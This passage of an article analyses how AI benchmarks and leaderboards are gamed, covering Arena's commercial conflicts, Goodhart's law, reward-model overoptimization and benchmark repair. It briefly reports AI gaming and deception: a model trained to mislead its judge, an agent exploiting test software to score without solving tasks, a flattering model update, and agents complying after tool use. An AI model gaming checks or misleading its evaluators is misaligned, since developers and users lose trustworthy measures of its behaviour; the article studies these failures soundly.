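Models complied in 26.9% of runs when they began by using a tool, compared with 2.1% when they began with text. In 29.5% of cases the model refused only after taking some action. A judge that read only the final reply would have counted these as clean refusals. Arena calls the ranking a preview and hasn't yet tested closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. No one argued with the models after a refusal, as a real user might.

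### Paid by the companies it ranks

Arena says the world needs a neutral third party to test whether AI is safe in real use and behaves as people expect, and that it has begun to take on this role. It also sells evaluations to AI developers. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026. The figure was $30 million in January, according to IT之家. Arena raised $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion at the start of the year.

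Arena's customers have an obvious interest in its public rankings, and some may also be its backers. The description of TechCrunch's *Equity* (2026), a podcast interview with Arena's founders, refers to the companies Arena ranks as backers. The founders claim "structural neutrality" and argue that Arena is harder to game than a fixed benchmark. Blind voting gives them some protection, because a voter can't favour a paying customer without knowing which model is which. The Alignment Index has less protection, because Arena defines the misconduct, chooses the detector and decides how to combine the results, and each choice can move a company up or down.

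None of this shows that Arena has favoured a customer, and its business would suffer if it did. *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, by the market-research firm Sacra, argues that trust is close to being Arena's product, and that any suspicion of softer treatment for paying customers could spread quickly. The firm still thinks Arena's business model creates the appearance of a conflict of interest, even if the scoring is sound. In the 2025 dispute over private testing, outsiders questioned the ranking's fairness without alleging that anyone had altered a score.

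Paid testing may matter more for what it teaches developers. If a company can buy detailed reports on how its agents fail, it can fix those failures, which is the purpose of the service, but it can also learn where the detector is lenient. Arena's own research shows how much its data can improve a model's ranking. On 2 October, it announced that training on 5 million of its votes, combined with explicit scoring criteria, had lifted an image model called FLUX.2-dev to second place on its live leaderboard. Voters may well have had good reasons to prefer the new images, but a lower measured rate of misconduct is good news only if the agents have stopped misbehaving.

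Without an imperfect outside measure, the public would have to rely mostly on the developers' own. OpenAI and Anthropic can study their models in far more detail than Arena can, but they choose what to publish, and neither can run its rivals' models on the same users' work. *The missing column*, a fargento blog post, accepts that a gamed alignment benchmark could make a dangerous model look safe, which is worse than overstating its coding skill. It still argues for public benchmarks, because they get "a thousand external eyes on whether the number is real". To check the Alignment Index, outsiders would need the sessions and the detector's verdicts, with users' private data removed. Under its current rules, Arena promises only a fraction of its data.

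## Why a corrected benchmark can be gamed again

Developers look for the easiest way to raise their scores on a corrected benchmark, just as they did on the original. This is a case of Goodhart's law, best known in a later version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) quotes his original wording, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once a government uses it for control.

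Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which this happens.

Regressional Goodhart comes from chance. A score is the true goal plus some error, so anyone who picks the highest score also tends to pick a lucky error, as a developer does by releasing the best-scoring of 27 private variants on Arena. If the goal and the error are independent and both follow a bell curve, the share of a lead that is real is

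real share = variance of goal / (variance of goal + variance of error)

When the variants' appeal varies by 20 Arena points and the voting error by 10, the share is 400/500, or 80%.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization goes beyond the range in which anyone has checked the measure. A reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then apply the same rule to answers several times as long. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems with AI agents, describes this as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the change can come suddenly.

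In causal Goodhart, someone raises a measure by changing a feature that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. For example, better chatbots tend to write longer answers, and asking GPT-4 Turbo for more detail raised its AlpacaEval win rate without making it a better model.

In adversarial Goodhart, a person or program with other aims exploits the measure. Dubois and colleagues acted as the adversary when they truncated answers to game AlpacaEval's length correction.

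These mechanisms often occur together, and fixing one may not fix the others. For example, collecting more votes reduces the error behind regressional Goodhart, but it only measures voters' preference for headings more precisely, without removing its effect on scores. Adversarial Goodhart is especially hard to stop because a maintainer who publishes a correction also shows developers what to exploit next.

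### Where developers put their effort

A small model with invented numbers shows when a correction works. Suppose a benchmark computes

score = quality + 0.5 · length + 0.3 · formatting + 0.2 · tone

A developer has 100 units of effort to spend. One unit of quality takes four units of effort, while one unit of length, formatting or tone takes one. Each unit of effort therefore earns 0.25 points if spent on quality, 0.5 on length, 0.3 on formatting and 0.2 on tone.

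| Benchmark | Where the effort goes | Rise in score | Rise in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | Length | 50 | 0 |
| Corrected for length | Formatting | 30 | 0 |
| Corrected for length and formatting | Quality | 25 | 25 |

The length correction works as its maintainers intended, but users still get nothing from it because the developer moves on to formatting. Improving quality becomes the best use of effort only after the second correction. A cheerful tone still raises scores, so a model that happens to be cheerful would rank a little too high, but no developer gains by working on tone instead of quality. A correction can therefore succeed without removing every bias, as long as each remaining shortcut raises the score less per unit of effort than quality does.

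This result depends on how much effort it takes to improve quality. If a unit of quality takes more than five units of effort, developers gain more points per unit of effort by working on tone. Quality probably becomes harder to improve as developers use up the easy improvements, so a correction that works today can stop working without any change to the benchmark. Maintainers can also increase the reward for quality. If harder questions and a better judge doubled the weight of quality in the score, quality would earn 0.5 points per unit of effort, as much as length earns without a correction.

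In the model, every unit of a feature also takes the same effort to add. In practice, one line in a system prompt may be enough to add the first units of tone, so a developer would take that gain under any benchmark and then work on quality. Some gaming would remain, but only up to a limit.

Another assumption is that the correction removes the effect of length without changing the weight of quality. Hu and colleagues disputed this for AlpacaEval's length control. If a correction cut the weight of quality from 1 to 0.75, improving quality would add only 0.19 points per unit of effort, less than improving tone would. Overcorrecting for one bias can therefore make another worth exploiting.

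Finally, the formula assumes a complete list of the ways to raise the score, which no maintainer can write. The constant-answer model used none of the listed features and still topped AlpacaEval by making the judge misread its prompt.

### When more training makes a model worse

In the effort model, misdirected effort leaves quality unchanged. Training against an imperfect measure can also lower quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this happens. Because human votes would have cost too much, the researchers replaced them with the choices of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models to predict its choices. They then optimized a chatbot against a smaller reward model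 and scored the results with the gold model.

They used both best-of-n sampling, in which the reward model picks one of n answers, and reinforcement learning with the PPO algorithm. Either way, the measured reward kept rising, while the true reward (the gold model's score) rose, levelled off and fell. The researchers described the true reward with two formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

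reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimized answers have moved from the chatbot's original ones. The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes the harm from optimizing further. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero.

| Method | Distance at the peak | True reward at the peak | Distance at which the gain is gone |
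|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | α / 2β | α² / 4β | α / β |
| Reinforcement learning | e^(α/β − 1) | β · e^(α/β − 1) | e^(α/β) |

With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, for example, the gain in true reward from best-of-n peaks at 0.8 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from more answers reduces the gain, which falls to zero at d = 4.

One of the test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, a small reward model picked "A sponge", and from 100 it picked a description of a tornado. It scored the sponge 0.23 and the tornado 0.90, while the gold model, which stood in for human judges, scored them 0.48 and −0.34. From 30,000 answers, the small model picked one about a pothole, which the gold model scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model was evidently an imperfect substitute for people too, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge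 that their experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

A leaderboard shows only the measured reward, so a developer cannot tell from it when the true reward has peaked. To find that peak, the developer needs a second measure whose errors differ from those of the first.

In these experiments, larger reward models and more comparisons generally produced better results. A penalty for moving away from the original chatbot had about the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues associated α with regressional Goodhart and β mostly with extremal Goodhart. They thought their models were too weak to show adversarial Goodhart and warned that the curves might stop holding once models could manipulate a reward model. By 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues had trained an 8-billion-parameter model that learned to mislead its judge.

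Later researchers found the same pattern in DPO and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the true reward. Adding a length correction to the training did not reduce the problem and may have made it worse. However, GPT-4 is itself biased toward longer answers and may have penalized the corrected models for brevity, which weakens this evidence.

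El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of optimizing a measure too much depends on the tail of its error distribution, meaning how common very large errors are. If they are rare enough, more optimization stops helping, but if the tail is long, more optimization can damage the goal. A mild preference for headings would be an error of limited size, whereas a top score for a constant answer that has no value to anyone is the sort of extreme error that a long tail contains.

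More preference data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward followed

peak gain ≈ a + b · √(log M)

where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are constants. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises √(log M) by only 40%. The gold model was again a program, and log M without the root fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, but both formulas imply sharply diminishing returns. The theory behind the result also implies that the safe amount of optimization grows only with the logarithm of the data. A developer who trains on Arena votes can't expect ten times as many votes to allow ten times as much optimization.

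### The Ladder

A leaderboard can limit what developers learn from it. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) examines how to do this for Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. Participants submit predictions for a test set whose answers they can't see, and the site publishes their scores. Each score reveals a little about the hidden answers.

Blum and Hardt showed that a participant can raise a leaderboard score without any skill. On a test of yes-or-no questions, the participant submits many lists of random guesses, keeps the lists that score above 50%, and takes the majority answer to each question. The majority vote adds up the lists' small advantages over chance, so the combined list does well on the leaderboard, but it is right only half the time on new questions.

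Their remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. If a participant's best score is 70.0% and the margin is one point, the Ladder shows 70.0% for a submission that scores 70.6%, so the participant can't tell whether it was slightly better or worse. For a submission that scores 72%, it shows the real score.

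Under Kaggle's rule, the error that an attacker can cause grows with the square root of the number of submissions, k. Under the Ladder, with n test questions, it is at most of the order of

(log k / n)^(1/3)

Increasing submissions from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the possible error by ten under Kaggle's rule, but raises the Ladder's limit by only about a quarter. The Ladder also did little harm to honest participants. When Blum and Hardt scored 1,785 submissions from a real competition with a version that sets its own margin, the ranking barely changed.

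The guarantee assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data must grow in proportion to the number of accounts to keep the same accuracy. Private variants on Arena resemble extra accounts because each one gives its developer another score. Arena knows which company owns each variant, so it could treat a company's variants as one participant and withhold small differences between their scores. This would make it harder for the company to pick a variant that scored well by luck.

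The Ladder would not stop a developer from selecting the variant that flatters voters most. It keeps a published score close to what the same scoring method would give on unlimited questions from the same source, where a judge that prefers long answers would still prefer them. It also would not have helped on AlpacaEval, where anyone could privately run the judge on answers to the public questions. Zheng and colleagues tuned their constant answer on questions from elsewhere, and OpenAI trained its flattering GPT-4o update on ratings from its own users, so neither used feedback from a leaderboard.

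### Rankings that survived ten years of reuse

Researchers had good reason to expect that reuse would ruin image-recognition tests. They had spent almost ten years raising scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labeled pictures, often by tuning on the test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt both tests with new images, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

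Every model scored lower. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line predicted the new accuracy from the old:

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 · old − 72.7%

ImageNet: new = 1.11 · old − 20.2%

Models scored lower on the new ImageNet test, but each percentage point gained on the old test came with a gain of 1.11 points on the new one. This slope matters more than the drop, because later models' lead over earlier ones would have shrunk on the new images if they had mostly learned the peculiarities of the old images. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder and that reusing the old test had done little damage.

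Blum and Hardt had already suggested an explanation. A researcher who checks only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best learns about as much from a test as from the Ladder, even if the test's owner publishes every score.

The rankings on preference benchmarks should survive a change of questions, as Arena-Hard-Auto's did when Feuer and colleagues tested it with Reddit prompts. They are less likely to survive a change of judge.

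Recht and colleagues could treat the label as the goal, because the right answer for a picture of a dog is "dog". In a preference benchmark, the judge's verdict is only a proxy for quality. If the ranking stays the same on a fresh set of questions, that is good evidence that models didn't win by memorizing the old ones. It is almost no evidence that the judge is unbiased, because the same judge will make the same mistakes on the new questions, and the constant answer would have won again. To test for bias, maintainers have to replace the judge with one that makes different mistakes, or compare the scores with an answer key.

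### Shortcuts in tests without a judge

Answer keys have weaknesses too. TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, began with 817 questions. Its creators intended models to write their own answers, as they explain in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, but they also offered a multiple-choice version with one correct answer and four or five incorrect ones. Many of the answers paraphrased one another, so a test-taker could look for the odd one out. Other researchers showed that a small program using this method could nearly match the best models without seeing the questions.

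In 2025 the creators released a version with only two options per question, similar in format and length where possible. Models could still exploit differences between the options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on half of the new pairs, again without the questions. On the other half, it chose the correct answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

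Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) identified part of the pattern in *Judging by the Cover*. A simple regression distinguished true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy using only six features of an answer's wording, such as its length and number of negations. The project's web page reports that 25% of true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. The pattern is partly legitimate, because "no" is often the right reply to a question about a misconception, but a model could exploit it without knowing any facts.

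Namjoo and colleagues then repaired the test a second time by deleting the pairs that contributed most to the pattern. They kept 476 of the 790 pairs, and the regression's accuracy fell to 52.2%. The ranking of 14 open models stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.915. But the repair targets only the six features they chose to measure. When they trained classifiers on the repaired set and tested them on pairs where the false answer was worded like a typical true one, Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, which is still worse than guessing.

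A repair can make the problem worse. One group of researchers cut HellaSwag, a test of common sense, down to a subset called GoldenSwag, where models that hadn't been trained to do so found it harder to pick the right option without seeing the question. But when Chandak and colleagues trained a model to do this, it scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on the original.

These experiments show that a shortcut exists, but a model that can read the question doesn't have to use it. Chandak and colleagues still recommend dropping the answer options. In their method, answer matching, a model writes its own answer and a second model checks whether it means the same as the correct one. On mathematics problems, DeepSeek v3 as the judge agreed with a rule-based checker almost perfectly when given the correct answer (0.98, where 1 is full agreement), but only moderately without it (0.72). Multiple-choice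 results agreed poorly with the checker (0.26). Switching to answer matching also changed the rankings of several models on the tests they examined. But it brings back a judge, and Zhao and colleagues found that judges sometimes accepted a blank space as a correct answer even when given a solution to compare against.

Programs that score agents can fail even when they use no judge. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reported in April that UC Berkeley researchers had built an agent that exploited the software running the tests. The agent solved no tasks but scored 100% on six of the eight benchmarks, about 98% on another and 73% on the last. As with the constant answer, this is not evidence that the published scores are false. But such weaknesses matter more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent that can run commands may come across one while trying to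 complete a task.

### Repair, secrecy, renewal and retirement

Maintainers who discover gaming can repair the test, hide it, renew it or abandon it. SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, has gone through most of these. It appeared in 2023 with problems from 12 public Python projects and scored each fix by running the project's own tests. Some of those tests rejected correct fixes. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers per problem, and published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified.

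On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark it had corrected eighteen months earlier, and advised other developers to do the same. It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One test required a specific function name that the problem never mentioned.

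The rate for the whole benchmark is lower, because OpenAI audited the problems that models found hardest. But 59.4% of the 138 audited problems is about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. If models could pass those only by having memorized the fixes, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Further gains would increasingly have come from memorization. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some original fixes, which were public and had probably been in their training data.

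Repairing a benchmark keeps old and new scores roughly comparable, as the similar rankings on the two TruthfulQA sets show. It works when the maintainers know the fault and can remove it without adding another. The answers to SWE-bench Verified were also already on the internet, a fault that no review of its wording could fix.

Keeping test questions private helps keep them out of models' training data. OpenAI now recommends unpublished tests written by experts, though it notes that they take a lot of resources. Developers can still learn a judge's preferences from any other set of questions. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faults in the test. Anyone could inspect the SWE-bench problems, but users of a private test have to trust its owner, who may also be selling a model.

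Renewal replaces the questions or the votes regularly, as Arena does with each day's visitors. Gao and colleagues calculated what it might achieve in training. If developers collect new feedback and train a new reward model for each of k equal stages, the true reward after the same total distance rises by

β · d · log k

At the old peak, the reward under reinforcement learning was β · d, so three stages would slightly more than double it (log 3 is 1.10). The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same across stages and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the stages become very short. It also covers only the errors that new feedback can correct. If the people who vote in the third stage like flattery as much as those in the first, the new reward model will also learn to reward it.

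Retiring a test removes the reason to game it, but developers then need a replacement. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer signs of memorized answers, but in a later audit it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. One company also can't retire a public benchmark for everyone. Epoch AI still lists SWE-bench Verified, though its page for the test labels it "Flawed", and researchers still report AlpacaEval scores long after its leaderboard stopped changing.
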